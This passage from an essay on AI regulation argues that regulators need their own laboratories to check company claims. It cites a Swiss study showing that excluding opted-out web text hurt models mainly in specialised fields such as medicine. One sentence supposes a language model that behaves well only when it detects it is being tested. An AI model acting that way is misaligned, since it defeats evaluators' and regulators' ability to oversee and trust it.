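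The university found the fault cheaply but couldn't have forced the company to admit it. The regulator had that power, but without engineers to check the company's excuses, it might have accepted them. A language model that behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested would raise the same problem, and so far no American AI regulator has both a laboratory and the power to hold back a product.

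Public models can also help regulators. Vincent and colleagues present public AI as an alternative to regulation, but their point about officials learning by building also applies to officials who write and enforce rules. Companies often say that a proposed rule would ruin their products, and only somebody who has trained a model under that rule can check. In 2025 Dongyang Fan and colleagues in Switzerland tested the opt-out rule that Apertus follows by training models with and without text from websites that had objected to AI training. Leaving out that text made almost no difference to the models' general knowledge but hurt their performance in specialised fields such as medicine, where a few publishers own much of the best text. A regulator with that result could reject a general complaint that opt-outs make good models impossible, while taking a medical developer's objection seriously.
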